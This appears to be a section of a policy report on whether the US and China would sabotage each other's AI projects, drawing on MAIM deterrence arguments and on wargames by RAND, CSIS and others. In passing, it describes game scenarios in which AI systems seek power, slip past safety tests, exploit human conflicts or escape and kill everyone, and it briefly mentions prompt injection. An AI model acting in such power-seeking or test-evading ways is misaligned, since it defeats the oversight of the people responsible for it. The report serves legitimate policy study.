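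China would also have to decide when to act. AI companies automate their research gradually, so the United States could keep adding compute without taking a step large enough to provoke an attack. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier limits if it proved faster. They also argue that a red line can be vague. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

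That example is easier than the case of AI, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed. A government might not know for months that a rival company had automated its research. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold, and suggest that if other communication failed, early acts of sabotage would show a rival where the line was. They also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a government no matter who carries it out. But a government could hardly learn China's red line from an attack that it blamed on Russia or on faulty equipment, though it might still slow down because it expected somebody to attack.

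Some critics doubt that even a believable threat would work. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a government which stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it might as well continue. This objection is weaker when sabotage is more likely to succeed or when the government gets more for stopping. Suppose, for illustration, that being the only country with superintelligence is worth 100 units and the project costs 10. If stopping is worth nothing, continuing is the better choice as long as the chance of successful sabotage is below 90%. If stopping leads to a slower joint programme worth 40, continuing is better only when that chance is below 50%.

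A threat therefore needs much less force when restraint brings something in return. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead to such agreements, because each side could check on the other and act against violations. They add that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky research methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These benefits would slow the race without stopping it, which is close to what happens in *AI 2027*.

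According to Delaney, the United States might respond by continuing its training in hardened sites or spreading it over many locations, or it might assume that China was bluffing, since China has often issued "final warnings" and done little to back them up. But most Americans would probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage. China could also plant malicious code in American models, or claim to have done so, which would make the military reluctant to trust them. Delaney thinks American restraint is more likely if China offers to limit its own AI too, because sabotage without such an offer would look like an attempt to take the lead.

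Delaney gives the three claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each on the assumption that the earlier claims hold. The product is about 25%. The same estimates also give the chances of the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to lose its power but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China delays American AI by six months, but the United States does not back down | 17% |
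| China delays American AI by six months, and the United States backs down | 25% |

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, but under the argument's definitions that happens in both of the last two rows, which total 42%. The estimates also don't clearly cover the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues would most like, in which the United States holds back because it expects an attack and China never has to make one. They are one researcher's judgements, but they show how uncertain the outcome would be after sabotage began, with the United States backing down in about three of every five cases.

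Those two cases are the main reason to question the recommendation as well as the prediction. RAND researchers warn that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early and start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger and that MAIM gives governments ways to manage it. They are right that the motive to attack would exist without MAIM. But a government that followed their advice would also prepare more ways to attack and leave its own data centres more exposed, so the policy itself would change the risk.

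### MIRI's conditions for a stable threat

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes "Threat of Sabotage" among four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. They take the basic idea from MAIM and explain more clearly what would keep the arrangement stable. Each country would need to be able to see what its rival was doing and disrupt it within the rival's breakout time, which is the time needed to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI.

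Suppose spies take three months to discover a secret project and their government takes two more to approve and carry out an attack. The attack would come in time to stop a project that needs nine months, as OpenBrain's final stretch does in *AI 2027*, but not one that needs only four. A country that knows it could be too late may attack before it has firm evidence, so short breakout times are dangerous even when nobody is trying to break out.

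Barnett and Scher are unsure whether such a system would last. Large training runs are fairly easy to detect and disrupt, but a developer might reach a dangerous capability by giving an existing model a little more training. Each act of sabotage also reveals weaknesses to the victim, and if the victim repairs them, the attacker may eventually run out of methods. Governments might also be too slow to develop those methods, or unwilling to use them. States have sabotaged each other's weapons projects outside a declared war, as with the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, but neither country could retaliate on anything like the scale that China or the United States could.

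MAIM would also require laboratories to be secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, but open enough for rival states to spy on the laboratories and sabotage them. Delaney draws the same conclusion and lists avoiding security level 5 as a possible policy for people who want MAIM to work. A company would find this balance hard to achieve, because a weakness that lets Chinese intelligence damage a training run may also let it copy the weights. A government that had just suffered a theft like the one in *AI 2027* would also have reason to reject such a policy.

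Governments could make this restraint more likely by agreement. Barnett and Scher suggest inspections modelled on the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed countries to fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. Governments could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres, much as they scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They could also ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines. If AI systems could already automate research, even a small stock of chips might allow a quick breakout, so governments might have to delete those systems and somehow prove the deletion.

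With enough of these measures, the arrangement would look much like the system for stopping AI development that Barnett and Scher prefer. Hendrycks and Khoja also want inspections eventually, but the two pairs disagree about whether the threat of sabotage is a good way to get there. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under that approach as high, the same as for an American national race to superintelligence. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium, compared with high for the race. They do not rate it lower because two countries that no longer feared each other might still rush to build superintelligence for profit and lose control of it.

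### Stokes's case for preparing extreme measures

*Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026, treats sabotage as an option that governments should study and might reject. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. The last two phases have no equivalent in MAIM, which is meant to keep either country from getting that far. But Stokes writes about AGI, not the superintelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent, so all four phases could pass without either country gaining complete dominance.

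While both countries are pursuing AGI, most of the useful work is preparation. CNAS recommends that the United States track the resources AGI requires and the performance of frontier systems, keep American technology from helping China, and open diplomatic channels. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to arrange further talks. Such a channel could help both countries explain their red lines and avoid sabotage.

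Once one country is about to build AGI, the other has its last chance to prevent it. The United States leads by some months, but Stokes thinks a surprise breakthrough could put China ahead. The American government would then have to choose among diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and strikes on Chinese data centres. News coverage focused on the strikes, as in The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). But Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com.

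If one country already has AGI, the "laggard state" could try to sabotage it by infiltrating the site or hacking its systems. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as saying that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The laggard could also steal the technology, and Stokes thinks China's own alleged thefts justify the United States in doing so. But he warns that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to steal technological secrets. Once both countries have AGI, an attack by one can no longer prevent the other from getting it, but could still limit the victim's use of it.

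At an online event on 3 September 2026, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He compared this to how earlier policymakers learned how nuclear weapons worked and then considered the policy implications. For a strike, agencies would need good evidence that China was close to AGI and that the planned target was essential to the project. They would also need to know whether China kept copies of the model elsewhere, because if it did, destroying one site might gain very little time.

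Setting this standard in advance could keep a president from ordering an attack based on a rumour. It would deter China only if China knew roughly what the standard was, though a secret standard would still help the United States plan an attack. CNAS also warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody outside the project can observe it. American agencies could then fail to recognise the moment they had spent years preparing for.

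### How effective sabotage would have to be

MAIM, the deterrence argument made by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires sabotage to be easy enough that a government will expect to lose its project. In *AI 2027*, American hackers achieve little against DeepCent even with Agent-2's help. Both accounts accept that a missile could destroy a data centre, so they disagree mainly about what a government can do without missiles. If cyberattacks and insiders are ineffective, MAIM depends on the threat of missile strikes, and OpenBrain's committee considers such strikes too extreme to be likely.

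The more effective sabotage in the slowdown ending would still fall short of what MAIM requires. When American attacks and DeepCent's own precautions slow DeepCent's research by 25%, a year's work takes 16 months, and when they slow it by 40%, it takes 20 months. Such a delay could be very valuable to OpenBrain, but DeepCent can still expect to finish, so it has little reason to give up.

Theft also weakens the motive for sabotage, because China has less need for a desperate attack while it can stay close to the United States by stealing. In the race ending, OpenBrain has improved its security to prevent another theft by the time China's leader asks for a pause, and many of the same improvements would keep saboteurs out. As a result, it is hardest for China to stop OpenBrain without missiles when it has the strongest reason to do so.

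## Exercises with players on both sides

*AI 2027* and the argument for MAIM both make assumptions about how each government would reason. In an exercise with players on both sides, a player chooses the rival's moves and can surprise the organisers. Such exercises therefore offer some evidence about whether people in a race would attack each other, although the rules may encourage them to. RAND's Day After AGI series doesn't offer this evidence because it simulates only the US government.

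### Theft and late attacks in Intelligence Rising

Three facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, published in its final form in the journal *Futures* in 2025, describes what they saw. A game usually had 8 to 12 players in teams of two or three, and the companies they played included Alphabet and Tencent. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training for such work.

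Each turn covers about two years, and each team takes two actions. Teams choose their actions without knowing what the others will do, and the facilitator then resolves them all at once. A team can also take an action in secret, which the facilitator resolves privately. To attack a rival, a team uses its cyber power for a hacking operation or its hard power for a military one. More power helps, but the outcome also depends on dice and the facilitator's judgement. An attack uses one of the two actions, so a government that hacks a laboratory has only one left that turn for regulation, diplomacy or anything else.

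Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in the games. Early on, teams used cyber power to steal or sabotage a rival's research. Companies spied often, and governments spied even more. Some teams used older methods. For example, the Chinese government bribed Chinese nationals at Western companies to pass on secrets. Many victims realised only near the end that poor security might have lost them everything they had achieved.

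The bloc with the best AI was often not the one with the most cyber power, so a late theft could suddenly change who was ahead. Defenders sometimes expected this and pooled their cyber power, but an unlucky roll could still defeat them. Occasionally a team gained such an advantage in cyber power that it won before anyone had built the game's most advanced AI. More often, cyber power decided the outcome by letting one side steal from another.

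Sabotage became more important as the leader approached that most advanced level, which in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching it. The attacker was usually a government working with a company from the same country. In one example, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close and launch a joint cyber operation to halt its research or, if the operation goes well enough, to steal the technology. Both would require the same access to Alphabet's systems, so the Chinese team does not have to choose between sabotage and theft in advance.

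Military force rarely mattered much before the end of a game. When it did, players usually fought over Taiwan. In about a third of the most recent games, China acted against Taiwan mainly because of compute, and its forces seized TSMC's chip factories. This set American companies back significantly, but disruptions to chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it. In a few games players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators never saw military conflict improve an ending. It destroyed data centres and safety research, deprived the teams of talented staff, and gave everyone a reason to deploy AI in a hurry.

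Some of these results resemble *AI 2027*, where theft also changes the balance between the two countries more than sabotage does. The games provide partly independent support for that pattern, because the facilitators had run all of them before the story appeared. But the players only chose to steal and did not determine whether the theft succeeded. They chose theft so often that it looks like an obvious move to people who understand the race.

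The results are less favourable to MAIM, because leading teams kept going even though a runner-up might attack. The facilitators now consider such an attack a predictable response when one country tries to build the most advanced AI alone. But their evidence cannot show how often the threat worked, because if a team slowed down for fear of sabotage, there would be no attack, and a facilitator recalling the game months later might not remember it as a case of deterrence.

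Players in second place sometimes started a conflict even when the leader had worked carefully on safety, because they expected the leader's AI to impose the leader's values on everyone permanently. This fits the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that rivals would fear a superintelligence even if its builders were competent. After watching such endings, the facilitators concluded that the two sides would often need an agreement guaranteeing each government's survival and autonomy, whoever built the AI first.

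When players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically, the race often ended in negotiations, but the teams had little time left and usually could not find terms that satisfied both governments. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply. Cheating was harder if the teams had put more effort into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated anyway. Some of these games ended in cyberattacks or military conflict.

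### How much the 43 games can show

The facilitators do not report how many games included an attack on an AI project. After only 17 of the 43 games, they filled in a form describing the main events and ranking the prominence of 11 themes, including espionage and military action. Their published results mostly use phrases such as "most games" and "quite a few games". A reader can conclude that theft was very common and that attacks by the runner-up happened repeatedly, but cannot calculate how likely either would be in another game.

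The same three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote about the results. They acknowledge that they may have steered the stories. They also shared lessons between games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers. Many players already knew one another, and all five conference games took place within the effective altruism community, where many people work on AI risk.

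The moves players made as the Chinese government need to be interpreted with particular caution. Of the 35 in-person games, 21 were in Britain, seven were in the United States, and none were in China. The facilitators noticed that most players were from the United States or Europe and felt much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Players usually portrayed China as consistent and at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. That could be a good guess about how Beijing would act, or it could reflect what these players thought a sensible government would do.

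Governments in a game may also be less likely to misunderstand each other when similar people play both. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was showing restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. British students playing both sides might have agreed on what those moves meant. If so, Intelligence Rising would understate how easily a government could mistake a precaution for the start of an attack.

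TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris that ended badly without an attack on any AI project. The 12 players were all former officials, academics or AI researchers. In the game's 2026, the American team stopped all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Both sides continued to race, and neither spent anything on safety research on the turn when human-level AI came within reach. In 2027 one team deployed a model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model escaped and killed everyone.

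The link between the export ban and an invasion came from the moderator, who was applying the designers' view of the world. TIME also reports that the non-profit behind the game expects extremely powerful AI within a few years and thinks it is highly likely to be dangerous. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris game, wanted players to leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things could go wrong. A game with that purpose can teach players a lot about a race, but it may be a poor guide to how often one would end in disaster.

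Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that US officials began meeting in the White House Situation Room in 2022 to prepare for AGI. They tried to anticipate American and Chinese actions and played the two countries against each other under different conditions. The participants included the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce. These officials might have to advise a president about sabotage, so their choices would be more informative than those of students, but the details are classified and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

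### Two games at the AI Futures Project

One player has published a short account of two of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises. People played the American and Chinese governments, AI companies, Europe and AI safety advocates. Another player controlled the AI systems and drew their goals at random from a set that included harmless and dangerous ones. The account has little detail on how the organisers decided whether an attack succeeded.

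In the first game, the US government was more worried about AI and more competent than the player expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the second game, "Optimal China", China had these qualities and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. Everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected in real life, and the AI systems won easily.

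China failed partly because it had little to offer. In the first game, the United States was likely to win the race if negotiations failed, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, China was behind in compute and could not persuade the American government to stop. That game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to improve its position.

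Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. A reply to the player's account suggests that this might have meant pressing much harder for a deal at the start, not necessarily attacking. In the game, China was falling behind, it feared American control, and negotiation had failed, which is close to the situation in which MAIM predicts sabotage. Yet the account does not describe a Chinese campaign to disable American AI before it was too late. The player may have thought such a campaign would fail, or players told to be "optimal" may think first of diplomacy.

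The account does include an attack on compute, in which non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's supply of AI chips. The player does not say who fired the missiles or what retaliation followed. The strikes made Taiwan more important because its factories' output was now larger relative to the remaining supply. For example, if the world had 100 units of compute and Taiwan produced four more each month, destroying 60 units would raise a month's production from 4% of the world's compute to 10%. An attacker that wanted the shortage to last would then have a reason to seize or destroy the factories too.

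In the game, the AI systems used every conflict between humans to advance their own goals. The American companies had not discovered that the systems wanted power, because their safety tests checked mainly for extreme behaviour. In Veld's scenario, AI systems also encourage a conflict between governments. The game and the scenario suggest that people at the AI Futures Project regard sabotage as dangerous partly because it distracts governments from the AI itself, but they do not show that real AI systems would exploit or encourage conflicts.

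Two games reported by one player cannot establish how often such events happen. Kokotajlo's comment that upheaval followed by a treaty occurs "quite often" in the exercises is broader evidence, but it includes no numbers. Practitioners writing in War on the Rocks argue that when organisers run a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why players reached their decisions, so they recommend a discussion afterwards. It would be useful to know whether the Chinese player in "Optimal China" ever considered sabotage and, if so, why continuing to negotiate looked better.

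### Red Kraken: a cyber campaign against logistics

In Red Kraken, an exercise CSIS ran on 21 July 2026, Republican and Democratic members of two US House committees played Washington against an AI agent. One side tried to gain time through cyber sabotage. The targets were mostly ports, railways and the software used to move cargo, and none was a frontier AI project.

The scenario began in the summer of 2027, when Chinese forces had effectively quarantined Taiwan. The agent wanted to delay American troops and supplies and put political pressure on the US government. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five concerned the AI and data used in transport. They included stolen login credentials, false sensor readings and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material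 that an AI system will read).

A side won at a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and the defenders put two on each of the ten targets. The attacker would need five tokens to win at any one of them, so it could win at four and choose which four. If it knew that the ports mattered most to the military, it would start there.

In the first of three moves that CSIS reports, the members of Congress divided their tokens between traditional infrastructure and the newer AI targets, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports. It disrupted them for about three to five days, while trains and aircraft continued to run. In the second, the Americans protected the main transport sites but left important commercial services exposed. The agent attacked the ports again, as well as logistics software and the companies that provide its IT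 services. In the third, the agent attacked AI-enabled logistics software that the Americans had left undefended, and tried to corrupt the data used to forecast demand and schedule cargo.

The agent's last move, altering the data behind a shipping schedule, closely resembles altering the data used to train an AI model, since both depend on the victim trusting bad information for some time. The attack on IT suppliers could also work against an AI company, which depends on outside firms for software and electricity. CSIS notes that Microsoft reported a real Chinese group, Silk Typhoon, trying to reach its targets through IT supply companies in 2025. These similarities make the methods plausible, but Red Kraken did not test them against an AI laboratory's defences.

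A three-day delay at a port can matter a great deal when troops and ammunition have to reach Taiwan before a crisis is over, but the same delay would usually make little difference to an AI project with a year of work left. To gain the same advantage, a saboteur would have to interrupt the project for much longer or attack very close to the end of the race.

CSIS concluded that a trained agent could imitate Beijing effectively. The agent adapted to the American defences, but no Chinese official faced the same choices for comparison. The practitioners writing in War on the Rocks want AI players in wargames but argue that designers need to calibrate them first. Designers could start by giving an agent like Red Kraken the situation before a past Chinese cyber operation that was not in its training material, and checking whether it chose targets similar to the real ones.

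### Which rules made attack attractive

In Red Kraken, the agent's role was to carry out a cyber campaign, so the design required it to attack. The players could choose only where to attack and what to defend. CSIS describes no American counterattack, and the agent apparently lost nothing when its operations became known, so the exercise gives little evidence about whether fear of retaliation would restrain China. The players in Intelligence Rising could choose not to attack, which makes their decisions more useful as evidence, but several rules encouraged them to attack.

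Secrecy made cyberattacks especially attractive. Teams usually built up hard power in public, where rivals could respond, but they could often build up cyber power in private, so the facilitators found its growth more destabilising. Players also seemed to think a cyberattack broke fewer norms than a military one. Real governments probably share some of that view, so this part of the game may be fairly realistic. The game is less realistic in letting a team plan and carry out a major operation in one turn, without years of preparation or arguments between agencies.

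The conditions for winning could encourage even a very dangerous attack. Suppose a team in second place has a 10% chance of winning if it does nothing. An attack has a one-in-three chance of success, which would raise the team's chance of winning to 40%, and failure would leave it at 10%. Attacking therefore gives the team a 20% chance overall. Now suppose the attack might also reduce global stability to zero, in which case everyone loses. A team that cares only about winning should accept up to a 50% risk of this, because it expects to lose anyway.

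A government would usually have more to lose than the team. Suppose it values winning at 100, coming second with its country intact at 60, and a general catastrophe at zero. Doing nothing is worth 64 on average. An attack with no risk of catastrophe is worth 68, so the government should attack only if that risk is below about 6%. But a government that expected to lose everything by coming second would value that outcome at zero, and would accept the same 50% risk as the team. The game is therefore most realistic if governments believe, as MAIM assumes they will, that they would lose everything if a rival built superintelligence.

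The end of a game also removes some reasons for restraint. A team that attacks on the final turn faces no retaliation, sanctions or war afterward, which may help explain why so much of the conflict in Intelligence Rising came late. A real government has no known final turn, but one that believed its rival would have superintelligence next month might act as though it were on the last turn. "Optimal China" creates similar pressure by starting nine months before superintelligence, but its Chinese player apparently still put diplomacy first.

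RAND's Breakwater, a two-player game from April 2026, is about preventive attack under uncertainty about AGI. Burdette and Demelash study the same problem with a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war. A two-player game is a poor way to study attribution, because a victim that recognises an attack also knows who carried it out, unless the rules allow for accidents or outsiders. But it could be a good way to study uncertainty, because organisers could run it many times, change only how much each side knows about the other's progress, and count how often a player attacks.

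## Exercises that simulate only the US government

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, all participants play senior US officials. They meet for two hours, discuss a crisis involving advanced AI, and recommend a response to the President. Because nobody plays China, the exercises can't show how two governments would react to each other. They are better evidence of how American officials would first decide whether action against a rival's AI project is worth the risk.

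### How a Day After AGI exercise works

RAND used the method long before it studied AGI. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 exercise about a future conflict between Iran and the United States and its allies. Researchers ran it six times over five months, revising it as they went. They had already used the approach, called "The Day After...", in studies of nuclear proliferation.

In the AI version, participants usually form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions with 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation, and a facilitator who plays the National Security Advisor. Participants speak for their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

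An expert first briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The facilitator then leads a discussion of the government's aims, the options its staff have prepared, and the likely consequences of those options. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the group advises the President again. At the end, the facilitator asks participants what they now think of their first recommendations. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants assume that technology and politics are otherwise much as they are today.

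RAND chose this format because it expects the government's AGI policy to develop mainly in response to crises rather than in advance. Notetakers therefore record which judgements the participants' decisions depended on, what capabilities they wished the government had, and which "playbooks", or prepared response plans, they wanted. Girven says the purpose is preparedness, not prediction. If a group recommends an attack, RAND can learn what officials would need to know before ordering one, but it does not treat the recommendation as a forecast.

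By October 2025, RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Many have nothing to do with sabotage. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption. Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise are more relevant because in both, American officials have to respond to Chinese progress in AI.

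### Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran six times. The scenario opens with American intelligence agencies reporting that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its system has passed a performance threshold that the company says represents AGI.

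If the six sessions were the usual size, they had between 60 and 96 participants in total. Girven says these included experienced policymakers, but the mix can vary widely in this series. In the four Robot Insurgency sessions, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had one official among 12 people. Findings about what participants wanted may therefore reflect the views of analysts as much as those of the people who would advise a president.

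In both turns, participants had to decide whether to believe a technical claim. China might be wrong about its deadline, and the American company had a reason to exaggerate because it wanted help. The Chinese programme is alarming because of its 12-month deadline more than its $200 billion budget. That sum would not be exceptional, since TIME reported in August 2025 that five American companies were together putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres.

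If officials think China has a 10% chance of meeting the deadline, there is a 90% chance that an attack would target a programme that would have missed it anyway, and they would risk retaliation in either case. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. With a similar aim, Stokes proposes that agencies work out in advance what intelligence would justify extreme measures.

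Many of the options participants raised would have sped up American AI without interfering with China's programme. Participants often advocated capital investment and looser energy regulation, and looked for proprietary, sensitive or even classified data that the government could give to laboratories. Some also recommended action to counter China's progress, but Predd and colleagues describe this action in terms general enough to cover anything from tighter chip export controls to a cyberattack. They also mention options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable in a crisis. The sessions are therefore evidence that some participants would take risks to stay ahead of China, but not that they favoured sabotage.

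Participants who expected a first-mover advantage, meaning that the first country to build AGI would gain a lead its rivals could not easily overcome, advocated a more aggressive response. The government could carry out that response only by bypassing its usual procedures. Participants' definitions of AGI also affected how much time they thought they had. An official who thinks of AGI as a very capable office worker can wait for the normal review by several departments, but one who expects it to quickly design better versions of itself may think that even a month's delay could never be made up.

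An invented example shows why this belief matters so much. Two advisers agree that a cyber operation would cut China's chance of building AGI first from 40% to 20%. They also agree that it carries a 5% risk of a military crisis, which would be a loss of 200 points for the United States, so the operation's expected loss is 10 points. One adviser thinks the United States would soon catch up if it came second, and puts the loss from coming second at 20 points. The operation's expected benefit is then only 4 points, so this adviser would oppose it. The other thinks China's lead would last and puts the loss at 200 points. The expected benefit is then 40 points, and this adviser would support the operation even if the risk of a crisis were almost 20%.

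The two advisers' underlying disagreement is about what AGI would do for the country that had it, so arguing about the risk of a crisis would not settle it. Participants in Two Moonshots seem to have recognised this problem. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last and what long-term benefits using AGI would bring.

The link between belief in a first-mover advantage and the advice participants gave supports part of the argument for MAIM, which assumes that governments will take great risks if they expect a rival's AI to leave them powerless. But RAND did not assign this belief, so participants who already favoured confrontation with China may have been more likely to hold it. RAND could test whether the belief affects the advice by giving some groups an intelligence assessment that the advantage would last and others one that it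 would not, then comparing their recommendations. This would take many more than six sessions, because people in the same room influence one another.

Participants also disagreed about whether falling behind China was a greater danger than AI's threat to humanity. Those more worried about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed up the United States. Those more concerned with safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Hendrycks and colleagues combine these positions because they expect the threat of sabotage to push both countries towards an agreement. The division in Two Moonshots suggests that American officials may not readily combine them.

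Cyber Surprise, which RAND published in March 2026, appears to come closer to a decision about sabotage. In its scenario, China reportedly fields a better AI system for cyber operations than any the United States has, and participants in about six sessions reportedly favoured acquiring or disrupting it. This account is secondhand and deserves little weight. If it is right, the participants considered both theft and sabotage, as the Chinese team did in Intelligence Rising. Theft would leave the Chinese system running, and disruption would remove the threat only until China repaired the damage.

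### The White House exercise of 2022

The classified planning exercise that Jake Sullivan convened in 2022 gave more attention to China's side, because officials played the United States and China as opposing sides. Most public information about the exercise comes from two interviews. Sullivan told TIME that the process had more than one meeting, so it probably involved more than one game. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House science office took part alongside government departments.

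The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, published in January 2026, adds that officials considered outcomes ranging from trade wars to real wars, as well as the possible arrival of AGI. Sullivan does not mention sabotage of Chinese AI in either interview. Officials who considered war are unlikely to have ignored sabotage, but nothing public shows what they thought of it.

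Sullivan told The Verge that every scenario had assumed American export controls on advanced chips would continue, when asked whether any had let the interests of private companies prevail over the government's. President Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, its second most powerful chip, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Sullivan conceded that not foreseeing this may have been "a failure of imagination".

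An exercise's assumption about chip export controls affects what sabotage could achieve. If China could buy advanced chips, it would recover from an attack sooner and have less reason to seize Taiwan's chip factories. An exercise that left the controls in place would therefore tend to make an attack on Chinese data centres look more useful than it would be under a looser policy.

RAND's exercises have a similar weakness, because participants assume that today's policies continue unless the scenario changes them. Sullivan thinks China's main constraint is chips, not money, power or talent. If so, $200 billion alone would not make the deadline in Two Moonshots believable, and participants would need to know how many chips China could obtain to judge how urgent the threat was. They might also find that export controls were a safer way to slow the programme than an attack.

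### After the President receives the advice

A Day After AGI exercise ends with the group's recommendation, so participants never learn whether the President would reject it, the operation would fail, or China would retaliate. Designers also write both turns in advance. In Two Moonshots, the American company asks for help in the second turn whether the group has recommended talks with China or an attack on China's programme, so a group that chose badly would not learn this from China's response.

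The second turn is also when a Chinese player would matter most. An American company may now have AGI, and the US government is discussing whether to support it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to consider sabotage in a situation close to this one. Participants can discuss what China might do, but no one has to decide on China's behalf whether US support is a reason to attack the company. CSIS's Red Kraken at least had an AI agent that could respond for Beijing, and RAND's own Breakwater has a second player.

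Participants also give up nothing by recommending an attack. In Intelligence Rising, a team that attacked used one of its two actions for the turn, and everyone could lose if global stability collapsed. A RAND participant can recommend cyberattacks on China, more money for American laboratories and new diplomatic talks in the same meeting. Nobody has to find the hackers, consult allies or explain a failed operation to Congress. Real principals would spend much of their time on such problems, which would probably keep some operations from ever reaching the President.

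Participants are not necessarily more aggressive than real officials, because doing nothing has no consequences for them either. If a group holds back and China would have built AGI first, the group never has to live with the result. An official who believed that a rival was months from a decisive advantage would feel pressure that a two-hour discussion can hardly reproduce. Former officials may also take some of the real consequences of acting into account, since they have seen operations go wrong. The worry about crisis stability in Two Moonshots suggests that participants did think about consequences, even though the exercise did not impose any.

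The choice of participants could make an aggressive response look more likely than it is. For the Robot Insurgency sessions, RAND began with people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added agencies with national security duties and policymakers who had shown interest in AI. Such a group may take rapid progress towards AGI more seriously than a real cabinet would. Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, told TIME in August 2025 that most people in the Trump administration probably thought a self-improving AI "explosion" was overblown. If officials are aggressive because they believe in a first-mover advantage, a sceptical administration would be slower to consider sabotage than the participants who held that belief. It might also change its mind suddenly, with very little time left to plan.

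RAND also partly determines whether sabotage comes up, because it writes the courses of action that participants receive from their fictional staff. In the Robot Insurgency series, it made small changes to these options between sessions to sharpen the discussion. If one group's list included a cyberattack and another's did not, a difference in their recommendations might be due more to the lists than to the participants.

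The exercises can still serve RAND's purpose. Even without knowing whether China would retaliate, a government can learn that it has no reliable way to check a claim about AGI. In Robot Insurgency, participants wanted completely different responses depending on whom they blamed for a cyberattack, which is a good reason to prepare for the question of who is responsible. RAND also plans to repeat scenarios with new capabilities or draft playbooks, so it could see whether better information makes participants more cautious. That would be useful evidence about how Washington might decide to attack, but not about whether the attack would work.

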